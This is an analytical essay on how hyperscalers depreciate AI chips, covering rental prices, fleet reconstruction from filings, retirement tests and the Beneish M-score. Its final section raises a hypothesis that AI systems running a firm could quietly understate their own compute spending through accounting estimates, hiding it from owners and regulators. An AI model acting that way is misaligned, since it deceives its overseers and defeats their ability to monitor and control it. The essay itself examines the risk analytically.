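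For a single chip, the front-loaded (sum-of-years-digits) charge doesn't follow the cash closely the whole way, contrary to Zeoli's claim. It equals 35% of the cash in year one, 54% in year two and 16% in year six, and reported profit rises at the end only because of the formula. A charge in exact proportion to the cash would be about $12,900 in the first year and $4,800 in each of the last three, leaving a book value of $14,300 after three years. Book value at that point would be $20,000 under straight-line depreciation and $11,400 under sum-of-years-digits, so the front-loaded method is closer but too low.

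The example also relies on spot prices from the shortage. If the owner had rented out the same chip on one-year contracts at the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' ranges, it would have earned about $15,800 in year one, $10,700 in year two and $8,300 in year three. With the same $12,000 a year after that, only 37% of the cash arrives in the first two years, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly. Straight-line depreciation fits that chip fairly well, and it fits a five-year fixed-price contract even better, at least until the contract ends. How much of a GPU's earnings arrive early therefore depends on how its owner rents it out and whether it was bought during a shortage.

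Other owners of fast-ageing equipment do pay attention to market prices. Zeoli gives the example of car rental companies, which set depreciation from used-car prices and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale value of its electric cars fell. Lenders who accept GPUs as security want repayment over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract. Zeoli takes this as a sign that lenders already see the decline in GPU values. This is weaker evidence than the car example, since a careful lender would want early repayment for almost any equipment.

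### Why growth flatters the margin

Under straight-line depreciation, a much larger share of the cash a chip earns is counted as profit when the chip is new than when it is old. A company with the same number of chips of every age reports the average share, and its total depreciation is correct. But a company that buys more chips every year owns mostly new ones. The four largest buyers spent about $230 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, and Zeoli puts their combined plans for 2026 at about $670 billion.

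When purchases grow by 50% a year, 61% of the chips in use are in their first two years, compared with 33% in a fleet of constant size. The table below applies the yearly cash and charges from the $40,000 example to whole fleets, as Zeoli does.

| Yearly growth in the fleet | Straight-line depreciation as a share of cash earned | Sum-of-years-digits depreciation as a share of cash earned |
|---|---|---|
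| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 31% | 41% |
| 75% | 29% | about 41% |

The six-year life is correct in every row. At 75% growth, the company reports 71 cents of profit per dollar of cash, compared with 60 cents for a steady fleet of identical chips. The 11-cent difference comes entirely from the age of the fleet. Assuming too long a life also lowers the depreciation charge, and growth enlarges that error too. Front-loaded depreciation almost completely removes the age effect, because its errors on individual chips largely cancel out across a fleet of mixed ages.

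The extra margin lasts as long as purchases keep growing. If purchases grow by 50% a year and then stay level, depreciation rises from 31% of cash to 34% in the first level year and 40% after five level years. If purchases halve instead, it rises to 38% immediately. The company would report thinner margins even if no chips failed, its accounting estimates stayed the same, and rents fell only as they usually do with age.

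The size of the effect is uncertain for the same reason as in the single-chip example, since the model gives every new chip the earnings of an H100 bought during the shortage. With the one-year contract prices, depreciation is 53% of cash at 50% growth and 57% in a steady fleet, a difference of three or four points instead of nine. B200 rents of nearly $7 in the autumn of 2026 suggest that new chips were again renting at a premium, which supports the nine-point figure for chips on short rentals. Meta uses its chips itself, so outsiders cannot observe their earnings curve.

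### When rivals' progress causes the depreciation

Economists have started to model depreciation caused by competition rather than use. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats an AI model as an asset whose value depends on its quality relative to other companies' models. When one company improves its model, customers move towards it, and rivals' unchanged models lose value. Even the leader's model depreciates quickly if the leader stops investing. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

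In the paper's equations, each company's stock of AI capability grows with its spending on computing and data, and shrinks at a depreciation rate that the equations determine, whereas ordinary accounting fixes that rate in advance. The simulations confirm that the mechanism works as the equations predict, but add no evidence that real companies behave this way. The paper is also about AI models, which, unlike chips, are cheap to copy and easy for customers to switch between.

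Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that an H100 could become obsolete within three years once competitors have Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system that runs finished AI models four to five times as fast. By that argument, H100 rents should have fallen fastest as Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers, but they rose because customers couldn't get enough Blackwells. A new chip lowers the rent of an old one only to the extent that customers can buy or rent the new one instead.

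Zhang and Zhang's model also includes an effect in the other direction. As AI gets cheaper, software developers build agents that use much more of it, and total demand for computing rises by more than the price falls. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* applies similar reasoning to older GPUs. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complete a task for about a fifth of the price of comparable closed models, and Ornn argues that demand for them keeps older chips useful. Ornn runs a market in computing, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the argument is consistent with the H100's rebound and CoreWeave's A100 contracts. The argument would be weaker if the surplus that appeared in November 2026 lasted, because customers who can choose their chips have much less reason to rent old ones.

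## Rebuilding a company's chip fleet from public data

Rents and resale prices are a good outside check on the depreciation of a company that rents out its chips. Meta mostly uses its chips itself, so an investor who doubts its depreciation has to work from its accounts and public information about its purchases. The aim is to estimate how many chips the company bought, when, at what price, and how long it kept them.

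### What the accounts leave out

None of the five hyperscalers gives depreciation its own line on the income statement, as the Wall Street Journal pointed out in February 2026 in *Big Tech Accounting Creates a Blind Spot in the AI Boom*. Daloopa, a financial data company, explains that they divide it among cost of sales, research and overheads, and give the total only in the cash flow statement or the notes. An investor who sees research costs jump can't tell how much of the rise comes from hiring and how much from GPUs. A rule that FASB issued in November 2024 will make companies break down the expenses on the income statement, which should make depreciation easier to find, but a total for each expense line would still combine chips with buildings.

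The notes on property are more useful because they give gross assets, the original price of everything the company has bought and not yet retired.

| Company | Line that contains the servers | Latest balance in the annual accounts | How often published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Servers and networking equipment | $172.5bn, December 2025 | Yearly |
| Microsoft | Computer equipment and software | $132.8bn, June 2025 | Quarterly since July 2025 |
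| Meta | Servers and network assets | $98.0bn, December 2025 | Quarterly |
| Alphabet | Technical infrastructure, including data centre land and buildings | $203.7bn, December 2025 | Yearly |
| Oracle | Computer, network, machinery and equipment | $30.3bn, May 2025 | Yearly |

Alphabet says servers and network equipment make up about 60% of its line, according to the note that edgar.tools (2026) reproduces. Oracle's line covers equipment with lives of one to six years. It excludes $16.5 billion of assets under construction, mostly computer equipment not yet installed (edgar.tools, 2026).

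The companies report accumulated depreciation, the total charged so far on all the property they still own, as a single figure, so even the average age of their servers is hard to work out. Meta's accumulated depreciation was $57.3 billion at the end of 2025. If all of it belonged to servers and network assets, they would be 58% of the way through their schedule on average, or about 3.2 years into a 5.5-year life. If Meta had already charged a quarter of the cost of its buildings and other equipment, the share for servers and network assets would be about $37 billion, and their average age would be 2.1 years.

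### Rebuilding Meta's purchases

In November 2026 Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and put his assumptions in a public spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to read, and because it has said more about its chip counts than its rivals.

Rajgopal separates three questions: whether Meta spreads the cost too slowly, whether it spends enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A rebuilt fleet helps most directly with the first. For the second, investors often use depreciation to estimate the spending a company needs just to maintain its current position, which Rajgopal says works when technology and prices are stable. Chip prices change, so a chip that Meta bought during a shortage stays in its accounts at a higher cost than the same chip bought a year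 later. An outsider therefore needs the price of each year's purchases as well as the number of chips.

The research group Epoch AI instead estimates purchases from the seller's revenue. Its *Methodology* (2026) multiplies Nvidia's data centre revenue by each buyer's share of it. Analysts' estimates suggest that Meta's share was about 11% up to 2024. Epoch AI raises this to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% the fraction of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI.

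Nvidia's data centre revenue was roughly $200 billion in 2025, so a 13% share means Meta spent about $26 billion. The figures below are the yearly depreciation on Meta's 2025 purchases alone.

| Assumed life | Meta's share 11% ($22bn) | Meta's share 13% ($26bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | $4.0bn | $4.7bn |
| 3 years | $7.3bn | $8.7bn |

A difference of two percentage points in market share changes the yearly depreciation charge by $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, while the choice between a useful life of 5.5 years and one of three changes it by more than $3 billion. A reconstruction can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how much a disagreement about useful lives affects the charge, even when the chip count is rough, but it can't establish which useful life is right.

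Counts of Meta's chips vary a good deal. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips that year and end the year with computing power equal to 600,000 H100s. Omdia, a market research firm, later estimated that Meta had bought only 224,000, although its count may not have covered the whole year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. At a 13% share of the 2025 shipments, Meta would have added the equivalent of roughly a million H100s that year. Either figure for 2024 then implies that about two-thirds of the fleet's computing power was less than a year old at the end of 2025. Older chips make up a larger share of the fleet's cost than of its computing power, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

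Meta's property table gives a partial check. According to edgar.tools, the original cost of its servers and network assets rose by $29.6 billion in 2025. If $26 billion of that was Nvidia equipment, only $3.6 billion is left for ordinary servers, storage and other suppliers' chips. Meta has been a large buyer of those chips, and in 2024 it bought about half of all the MI300X chips sold by AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. Some of the new Nvidia equipment was probably still waiting to be installed at the end of 2025 and so was counted as construction in progress, which doesn't depreciate. That balance rose by $23.7 billion to $50.5 billion.

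Meta's property table also doesn't cover a growing part of its computing, the capacity it rents from Google and CoreWeave, because the owners depreciate those machines. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note puts its non-cancellable commitments at $237.67 billion at the end of March 2026, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers and data centres. Another $182.88 billion is for leases that hadn't started. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria, and warns against using its figures to value a company's assets.

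So Rajgopal's reason for choosing Meta is now a little weaker. Meta's lack of rental income also means that an estimate of its fleet can't be checked against rental revenue. Epoch AI could do this when it rebuilt CoreWeave's fleet. It multiplied its chip counts by typical rents and got $4.93 billion for 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

### How retirements test an assumed life

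The accounts do contain some evidence on whether a life is right, because companies remove equipment from their books when they retire it. Suppose a company depreciates the imaginary $120 server over six years but scraps it after four. It takes the $120 out of gross assets and the $80 charged so far out of accumulated depreciation, and records the other $40 as a loss. The age of the server when it left follows from the two amounts:

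age at retirement = assumed life × (accumulated depreciation removed ÷ original cost removed)

The server's age at retirement is 6 × 80/120, or four years. If the company had kept it for six years or longer, the cost and accumulated depreciation removed would both be $120. A company that regularly removes much more cost than accumulated depreciation is retiring machines early, and its assumed life is too long.

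Companies don't publish these two amounts for their servers. An outsider can estimate them for all of a company's property, using an identity for each:

- closing gross assets = opening gross assets + additions − retirements
- closing accumulated depreciation = opening accumulated depreciation + the year's depreciation − depreciation removed with retired assets

The comparison misses early retirements that a company plans in advance, such as those behind Amazon's $920 million charge in late 2024. Accelerated depreciation brings the book value to zero before the company retires the server, so the server looks as if it had lasted six years. Anyone running the comparison should also look for such charges.

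Even without the second identity, the amount a company retires is a clue to how long its servers last. If purchases have grown by 50% a year to reach $60, the company bought $17.78 of servers three years ago and $5.27 six years ago. It would retire more than three times as much this year if its servers lasted three years than if they lasted six.

### Microsoft and Alphabet

Epoch AI applied the first identity to Microsoft for the second half of 2025. Microsoft's gross assets were $298.6 billion at the end of June, according to edgar.tools' *MICROSOFT CORP PP&E Disclosure* (2025), and $366.1 billion six months later, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Property, Plant and Equipment, Gross of MICROSOFT CORP*, which uses SEC data. Computers and network equipment accounted for 57% of the growth and buildings for 39%.

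Epoch AI's measure of Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $3 billion less than the growth in gross assets, even though retirements should make gross assets grow by less than the company spends. The gap arises because the measure counts equipment only when Microsoft pays for it, and Microsoft had received about $16 billion more equipment than it had paid for. Adding the $16 billion gives the following reconstruction.

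| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Opening gross assets | $298.6bn |
| Capital expenditure | + about $64.5bn |
| Rise in unpaid equipment bills | + about $16bn |
| Retirements | − about $13bn |
| Closing gross assets | $366.1bn |

Epoch AI believes that most of the $13 billion in assets Microsoft retired was servers and network equipment at the end of its life. The exact share can't be calculated from the accounts, because Microsoft publishes only the net change for each type of asset, not additions and retirements separately. If all the retirements were servers and network equipment, that category made up 64% of additions, compared with 57% of net growth.

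At face value, the $13 billion supports the critics. It comes to about 20% a year of the $132.8 billion of computer equipment that Microsoft owned in June, which had grown by about 40% in the previous year. A company whose fleet always grew at that pace would each year retire about 6% of the fleet's cost at the start of the year if every machine lasted six years, and about 23% if every machine lasted three.

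The inference is weak. The $13 billion is a small difference between large numbers, so if the true additions were 10% lower, the retirement rate would drop to about 7%, close to what a six-year life implies. The total also includes buildings and leased assets. And a company may retire several years' worth of fully depreciated servers at once, which would make retirements in one half-year unusually high. The second identity would help by showing whether the retired equipment still had any book value.

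For Alphabet, the second identity is easier to use. The Wall Street Journal put Alphabet's 2025 depreciation at $21.1 billion, but its accumulated depreciation rose by only $19.1 billion, from $79.4 billion to $98.5 billion. Retirements therefore removed about $2.0 billion, ignoring smaller adjustments such as exchange rates. Alphabet owned roughly $85 billion of servers and network equipment at the start of the year. A company with a fleet of that value, growing 40% a year and depreciated over six years, would have removed nearly $10 billion of accumulated depreciation if it scrapped servers after three years, or about $5 billion if it kept them for six.

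Alphabet thus retired less equipment than even its six-year schedule suggests, which is consistent with Google's claim that it still runs AI chips that are seven or eight years old. Microsoft's figure suggests the opposite, although both companies generally assume six years for servers. Alphabet's figure is better evidence because it involves fewer estimates, but it would also be low if Alphabet kept machines on its books after switching them off.

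No hyperscaler discloses enough to run the full test on its servers alone. Microsoft and Meta come closest because, according to Epoch AI, only they publish gross assets by category every quarter. Amazon reports servers and networking equipment as a separate category, but only once a year. Alphabet and Oracle report servers together with other assets, so the test covers each company as a whole.

Most GPUs were still too new at the end of 2025 for better disclosure to settle the argument about their useful lives. In its reconstruction of CoreWeave's fleet, Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 497,000 GPUs in use at that point, including about 247,000 added in 2025, 197,000 in 2024 and 44,000 in 2023. About nine in ten were less than two years old. Even if every GPU failed or became worthless after three years, CoreWeave would have had only about 9,000 to retire, all from 2022. The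 few retirements in the reconstruction come from Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave scrapped about half of its 2022 chips during 2023.

The GPUs that companies bought in 2023 turned three in 2026, and the much larger purchases of 2024 will do so in 2027. If GPUs leave service after three years, the accounts for 2026 and 2027 should be the first to show large retirements or early write-offs. If the accounts show neither, that would be evidence against a three-year life, but not against Burry's other argument, that old chips may keep running while earning very little.

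### A table of the fleet

Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a fleet table that investors can audit. To test retirements, the table would need to show, for each year of purchase, what the chips cost, how much depreciation has been charged, how many chips have been retired, and how much book value those had left when they were retired. If the company had bought $10 billion of GPUs in 2023 and retired $4 billion of them by the end of 2026, with $2 billion of that not yet depreciated, a six-year life would be hard to defend. If it had retired only $100 million of them, the critics would have to rely on falling earnings alone.

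Gillis's petition to the SEC asks for much the same information, plus how heavily companies use the equipment. Usage data would help identify chips that stay in service but do little, which a list of purchases and retirements can't show. Companies might object that the table would tell competitors how much computing power they have, though Meta announced its chip target in January 2024 and CoreWeave gave its year-end GPU counts when it filed to go public.

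## The depreciation index in earnings manipulation screens

No company publishes the fleet table that Rajgopal wants, but investors can run a statistical screen on any company's published accounts. The best known is the Beneish M-score, which combines eight ratios to flag likely earnings manipulation. *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) introduced the score, which was developed from a sample of companies that had manipulated their earnings. Some of the ratios detect distortions in the accounts, such as unpaid customer bills that grow faster than sales, and others detect conditions that might tempt managers to cheat. One of the eight, the depreciation index, rises when a company depreciates its assets more slowly, as the hyperscalers did when they extended the useful lives of their servers.

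The formula multiplies each ratio by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A higher score means manipulation is more likely, and the usual cut-off is −1.78. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, puts the probability of manipulation at that cut-off at about 3.75%, so a company just above it is probably not manipulating its earnings.

### How the index works

The index takes two steps:

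- depreciation rate = depreciation ÷ (depreciation + net property)
- depreciation index = last year's rate ÷ this year's rate

Net property is the year-end book value of all the company's property and equipment. Adding back the year's depreciation gives roughly the amount the company could have depreciated that year, and the depreciation rate is the share of that amount it actually depreciated.

Suppose a company charges $30 of depreciation and ends the year with $90 of property. Its rate is 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. The next year it charges $20 and ends with $100, so its rate is 20/(20 + 100), or 16.7%. The index is 25% divided by 16.7%, which is 1.5. (These are the first-year figures for the imaginary $120 server, with a four-year life and then a six-year one.)

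A depreciation index of 1.5 barely raises the manipulation score. *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, a set of lecture slides by Beneish (2023), lists a weight of 0.115 for the index, so moving it from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.0575. The receivables index, which tracks unpaid customer bills relative to sales, has a weight of 0.920. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it averaged 1.465 for manipulators and 1.031 for other companies. That difference adds 0.40 to the score, about seven times as much as the change in the depreciation index.

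*Formulas for detection* (Harrington, 2005), an article for fraud examiners, lists the depreciation index as one of three ratios that were less indicative of manipulation than the other five. The cases in Beneish's slides are consistent with this finding.

| Company and year | Depreciation index | M-score | Above −1.78? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satyam, 2007 | 1.29 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Satyam, 2008 | 1.35 | −1.84 | Narrowly not |
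| Kangmei Pharmaceuticals, 2017 | 1.47 | −1.11 | Yes |
| Wirecard, 2017 | 0.98 | −1.16 | Yes |
| Carillion, 2016 | 1.02 | −2.11 | No |
| WorldCom, 2001 | 0.88 | −2.65 | No |

Setting every depreciation index in the table to 1 would not move any company across the cut-off. Satyam's 2007 score came almost entirely from its asset quality ratio, which had jumped to 7. WorldCom, a telephone company, is the most relevant case because it inflated its profits by recording ordinary running costs as long-lived assets. Its depreciation rate had risen that year, so the index made manipulation look less likely.

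### Alphabet with and without a longer life

Alphabet is a good test because it lengthened its estimate of its servers' useful lives in 2023 and announced no change to it in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from its *Form 10-K* for 2023, and the later ones from its accounts for 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $13.5bn | $11.9bn | $15.3bn | $21.1bn |
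| Net property | $112.7bn | $134.3bn | $171.0bn | $246.6bn |
| Depreciation rate | 10.7% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Depreciation index | – | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

In 2023 Alphabet's depreciation fell by 11% while its property grew by 19%. Without the longer useful lives, it would have charged about $15.8 billion in depreciation, $3.9 billion more than it did. Net property would have been $3.9 billion lower, so the sum of the two would still have been $146.3 billion. The depreciation rate would have been 10.8% and the index 0.99. The change in estimate therefore accounts for the entire 2023 signal.

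The signal disappeared in 2024, when Alphabet kept the six-year life and the index was 0.99 because both years used the same assumption. The index can even make a company look cautious after an extension. When the company that buys one $120 server a year extends every life from four years to six, its depreciation rate drops from 40% to 21%, which gives an index of 1.90. Over the next five years the rate climbs back towards 29%, which keeps the index below 1.

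This limits the index's use in the dispute over AI chips. Critics such as Burry object to the level of the estimate, saying that six years is too long for a GPU. A company that has always depreciated its GPUs over six years has nothing unusual in its index, even if every chip is worthless after three. The index also wouldn't change if a company switched from buying ordinary servers to buying AI machines. Comparing depreciation rates between companies with similar equipment would test the level more directly, but most of the accounts combine servers with buildings.

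### A high index with no change in estimate

Alphabet's index was 1.04 in 2025, although the company still depreciated its servers over six years. Most of the excess over 1 came from assets not yet in service, such as unfinished data centres and servers awaiting assembly. These count as property but don't depreciate yet, and they rose from $50.6 billion to $78.6 billion during the year. Excluding them from net property in both years lowers the index to 1.01.

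The effect can be much larger in a company that is just starting to build. Suppose a company buys $120 of servers at the start of each year and depreciates them over six years. It charges $120 of depreciation a year and ends each year with $300 of net property, so its depreciation rate is 120/(120 + 300), or 28.6%. If it then spends $300 on a data centre that is unfinished at year-end, its rate drops to 120/(120 + 600), or 16.7%. The index is 1.71, not far below the 1.90 that results from extending the lives of a whole fleet by two years.

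A younger fleet also raises the index. The annual charge stays the same while the book value shrinks, so a server's depreciation rate rises with age. For a $120 server with a six-year life, the rate is 17% in the first year (20/120), 25% in the third (20/80) and 100% in the last. A company that speeds up its purchases has a larger share of new servers, which lowers its overall rate.

If the company in the example doubles its purchases to $240 a year, depreciation rises to $140 and net property to $400. The rate is 25.9% and the index 1.10. If purchases keep doubling every year, the index reaches 1.14 in the second year, then falls to 1.01 by the fifth, when the mix of old and new servers has almost stopped changing. A jump in spending therefore raises the index, which returns to near 1 if spending keeps growing at a steady rate, even a rapid one.

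Servers that arrive late in the year have a similar effect. A $120 server installed on 1 October adds $5 of depreciation and $115 of net property by the end of December, a depreciation rate of 4%. All of these effects applied to the hyperscalers in 2025, when they were building data centres and buying servers faster than ever. An investor who sees a high index should check first for construction and late deliveries, and then for a disclosed change in useful lives.

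### The other ratios that a longer life affects

Extending useful lives raises the M-score through accruals as well as the depreciation index. Accruals are roughly a company's reported profit minus the cash from its operations, and a longer life raises profit but not cash. The formula divides accruals by total assets and gives the result its largest weight, 4.679. Alphabet's 2023 extension added $3.0 billion to net income, about 0.75% of its total assets. That raised the score by just under 0.04, almost exactly as much as the higher depreciation index did.

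The gross margin index has the opposite effect. It is last year's gross margin (the share of sales left after direct costs) divided by this year's, so it rises when margins fall. The formula treats a rise as a warning because falling margins give managers a motive to manipulate earnings. Lower depreciation improves the margin and so lowers the index. If all of the $3.9 billion reduction in Alphabet's depreciation was in cost of sales, the better margin lowered the score by about 0.01. The effects on the remaining ratios were even smaller.

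The 2023 extension raised Alphabet's score by a total of about 0.06, from −2.68 to −2.62. The next table gives the full calculation, using year-end balances from the accounts.

| Ratio | A higher value means | Weight | Alphabet 2023 | Alphabet 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables index | Customers owe more relative to sales | 0.920 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Gross margin index | Margins have worsened | 0.528 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
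| Asset quality index | More assets of uncertain benefit | 0.404 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sales growth index | Sales grew faster | 0.892 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Depreciation index | Depreciation has slowed | 0.115 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| Overheads index | Selling and administration cost more relative to sales | −0.172 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Accruals to total assets | More profit without matching cash | 4.679 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
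| Leverage index | More of the assets are financed by debt | −0.327 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| M-score (including the constant, −4.840) | Manipulation is more likely | | −2.62 | −2.64 |

The scores for the two years are nearly the same, even though Alphabet changed the assumed useful lives of its servers in only one of those years.

### Whether the score would flag a hyperscaler

On these figures, Alphabet's M-score is far below the cut-off for flagging a company. Its 2023 score corresponds to a probability of manipulation of about 0.4%, close to the 0.4% to 0.5% that Beneish's slides give for the whole economy in the two years before past recessions. The score is also well below the stricter cut-off of −2.22 that Harrington mentions for a five-ratio version of the model.

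To reach an M-score of −1.78 through the depreciation index alone, Alphabet would have needed an index of about 8.6, which means cutting its depreciation rate to roughly 1%. Through accruals alone, it would have needed an extra $72 billion of non-cash profit, nearly as much as its entire net income of $73.8 billion that year.

The screen would also miss a much larger error than any the critics allege. Suppose Alphabet should have charged twice as much depreciation in 2025, and so overstated its pre-tax profit by $21.1 billion, or 3.6% of its total assets. That would have raised its score by at most 0.17. The reported score was −2.64 and the corrected one would be about −2.8, both well inside the range for honest companies.

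Heavy investment in servers also tends to lower the score. Depreciation reduces profit, but the formula's operating cash flow excludes the cash spent on servers, which counts as investment. So a company with a lot of depreciation reports less profit than operating cash flow, and these negative accruals lower its score. In 2023 depreciation alone took 0.14 off Alphabet's score. If a company records only half the depreciation it should, depreciation still lowers its score, but by less.

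The other hyperscalers would have different scores because their sales growth, margins and receivables differ. Extending server lives would push one of them over the cut-off only if its score was already within about 0.1 of it. Companies that specialise in renting out GPUs are more likely to be flagged, but mainly because their sales grow so fast. If Alphabet's sales had doubled in 2023 and its other ratios had stayed the same, its score would have been −1.80, almost at the cut-off. A flag on a company like CoreWeave would therefore be weak evidence about its depreciation.

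Reading the ratios one at a time is more useful than looking only at the total score. The online calculator at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business gives the total and compares each variable with the sample averages. Beneish's slides label Kangmei's index of 1.47 "Declining depreciation rate" and mark Carillion's 1.02 as neutral. An investor who checked Alphabet this way in 2023 would have noticed its index of 1.31 and looked for the reason, which was in the notes to the accounts.

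Flags from such models are weak evidence. Beneish gives an example based on seven fraud models and US accounts from 1979 to 2016. A model that caught 70% of the roughly 310 frauds would also wrongly flag 40% of about 136,000 honest sets of accounts. Of its roughly 54,600 flags, 217 would be frauds, or about one in 250. He calculates that auditors who followed up every flag would spend about $65 billion to avoid $34 billion of losses. He thinks the M-score does better than its rivals and pays off for investors, but he developed it himself. Years earlier, he told Harrington that "the best rate of success we had is 50 percent".

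### Whether managers use estimates to reach profit targets

*Mandatory Disclosure and Management Discretion* examines changes in estimates across many companies and finds that managers time material changes according to how they will affect the chances of meeting or beating earnings expectations. Investors usually reward companies that meet or beat expectations with higher share prices. They reduce this reward when a favourable change in estimate helped, but not by enough, and they reduce it more when information about the change is easy to find. Accounts that contain such changes are also more likely to include misstatements and to attract SEC inquiries.

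These results cover many kinds of changes in estimates, so they provide little evidence about server lives in particular. A change can also be correct even when a company times it to help its earnings. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, describes a paper by academics at the University of Richmond and elsewhere that assumes most changes are "fully justified and reasonable" and looks for manipulation in when companies record them. For example, a company might have good evidence in March that its servers last six years but wait until a weak quarter to change its estimate. On average, material changes in estimates make earnings better at predicting future cash flows, as one would expect if most of them are honest corrections.

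The timing of the hyperscalers' useful-life changes gives little support to the idea that they were trying to raise profits in weak quarters. Most of the changes took effect on the first day of a financial year, which spread the benefit over all four quarters and let the companies announce it beforehand. Waste Management, by contrast, made most of its changes in the fourth quarter. Meta's two extensions in 2022 are the exception because they took effect during the year. The hyperscalers could still have chosen a convenient year, such as 2022.

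Castillo's calculation that Microsoft would have missed expectations without its 2022 extension is a weaker example than it appears, because Microsoft had told investors about the change and its expected effect in advance. Analysts had probably included the extra profit in their forecasts, which would have been lower without the extension.

Wu, Yang and Lu (2015), in *Are accounting estimate changes associated with an aggressive earnings effect?*, studied changes in depreciation rates and bad-debt allowances at listed Chinese companies from 2003 to 2011. The further a company's estimate was from the industry level, the more likely the company was to move towards that level. This tendency was stronger among companies whose estimates had been aggressive (favourable to profit) than among those whose estimates had been conservative.

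The hyperscalers also converged, with four of the five assuming a six-year useful life by mid-2024. They did so by lengthening their estimates, so the conservative companies moved towards the aggressive ones. They may have learned from one another that servers last longer, or none may have wanted to report lower profits than a rival with the same machines. Either explanation fits the convergence, so agreement on six years is only weak evidence that six is right.

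Disclosed changes to useful lives are rare in most industries. Audit Analytics' *Russell 3000 Changes in Depreciation Estimates* (2017) found seven in one quarterly filing season among the roughly 3,000 large US companies in that share index, or about one in 430. The five hyperscalers made at least twelve between January 2020 and January 2025. This is partly because companies only have to disclose material changes, and servers are a much bigger part of a cloud company's costs than equipment is for most businesses. Audit Analytics wrote in an earlier post, *Changes in the Useful Lives of Depreciable Assets*, that such changes at least make results harder to compare between years, and at worst can be serious earnings management.

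Managers can also reduce depreciation by delaying purchases. *The Timing of Asset Purchases to Achieve Earnings Thresholds* finds that companies delay capital spending to reach earnings thresholds and make up most of the shortfall in the next quarter. The paper documents this in industries where equipment typically has a useful life of about seven years, close to the six that most hyperscalers use for servers. Delaying $10 billion of servers by one quarter would save about $417 million of depreciation in that quarter under a six-year life. But the company would go without that computing power in the meantime, a drawback that lengthening the useful life doesn't have. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose steeply through 2025, so there is no sign that they were delaying purchases to protect their profits.

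## How compute accounting could hide what an AI-run firm spends on its own systems

Critics of the hyperscalers' depreciation worry that it overstates profit, but useful-life estimates also affect how much a company appears to spend on computing. Some of that computing serves customers. The rest is own-use compute, which the company uses to train new models, run experiments on them and do its own work with AI, such as writing its software.

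Now imagine an AI-run firm, a company in which AI systems make most of the operating and financial decisions. Its owners, its lenders and perhaps a regulator would want to know how much of its money goes on running and improving those systems, much as shareholders want to know what a chief executive is paid. The worry is that the accounts wouldn't tell them. The argument has four premises:

1. Own-use compute is one of the firm's largest costs.
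2. Its reported size depends on estimates, such as how long servers last and which computing jobs count as research.
3. The firm's AI systems would make those estimates.
4. Outsiders see only totals, which look much the same whether the estimates are right or wrong.

If all four hold, the systems could understate what the firm spends on them without forging an invoice or hiding a payment.

This is a hypothesis. None of the companies in the depreciation dispute is AI-run, and there is no documented case of an AI system distorting a company's estimates to hide its own computing costs. But companies run by people already make the same estimates and publish the same totals, so most of the argument can be tested on them.

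### How large own-use compute is

The best public figures are for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Epoch AI's company spending breakdown puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, so about 60% of this compute spending was for the company itself. Both numbers come from press reports. The $2.7 billion slightly overstates inference spending because it counts the whole cost of serving customers as compute, and the training figure may leave out the compute for staff's everyday use of the models.

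Computing for internal use would matter far more in an AI-run firm. AI systems would negotiate its contracts and write its code, so the cost of running them would be the equivalent of payroll. An accountant could reasonably record that cost under research, administration, sales or the cost of whatever product the systems were working on, since the computing is used neither to train models nor to serve customers.

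Own-use compute is likely to grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", with AI increasingly building its own successors. He says Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan has a strong reason to spend heavily on its own systems, whoever runs it.

### Splitting compute between research and customers

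US accounting rules treat research costs as an immediate expense. But a server that a company could also use for other work stays on the books as an asset, and its depreciation counts as a research expense while researchers use it. If the same server handles customer queries in the afternoon and trains a model at night, the company has to divide the depreciation between the two uses, usually by some measure of hours used, because there is no invoice to determine the split.

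Alphabet spreads large compute costs across several parts of its accounts. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for 2025 includes depreciation of data centres and servers in both cost of revenues and research and development. Alphabet reports its shared work on frontier models under "Alphabet-level activities", a central pool, rather than charging it to Google's services or cloud business.

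If Alphabet had moved a tenth of its 2025 depreciation, about $2.1 billion, from research to the cost of revenues, the cost of revenues would have been 1.3% higher and operating expenses 1.9% lower. These two lines rose by 11% and 22% that year for ordinary reasons, so an outsider could not have spotted the change. Nothing suggests that Alphabet's split is wrong.

Microsoft discloses even less. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in July 2026 that operating expenses had risen 10% in the latest quarter because of investment in "R&D compute capacity, talent, and data", without separating the compute from the salaries.

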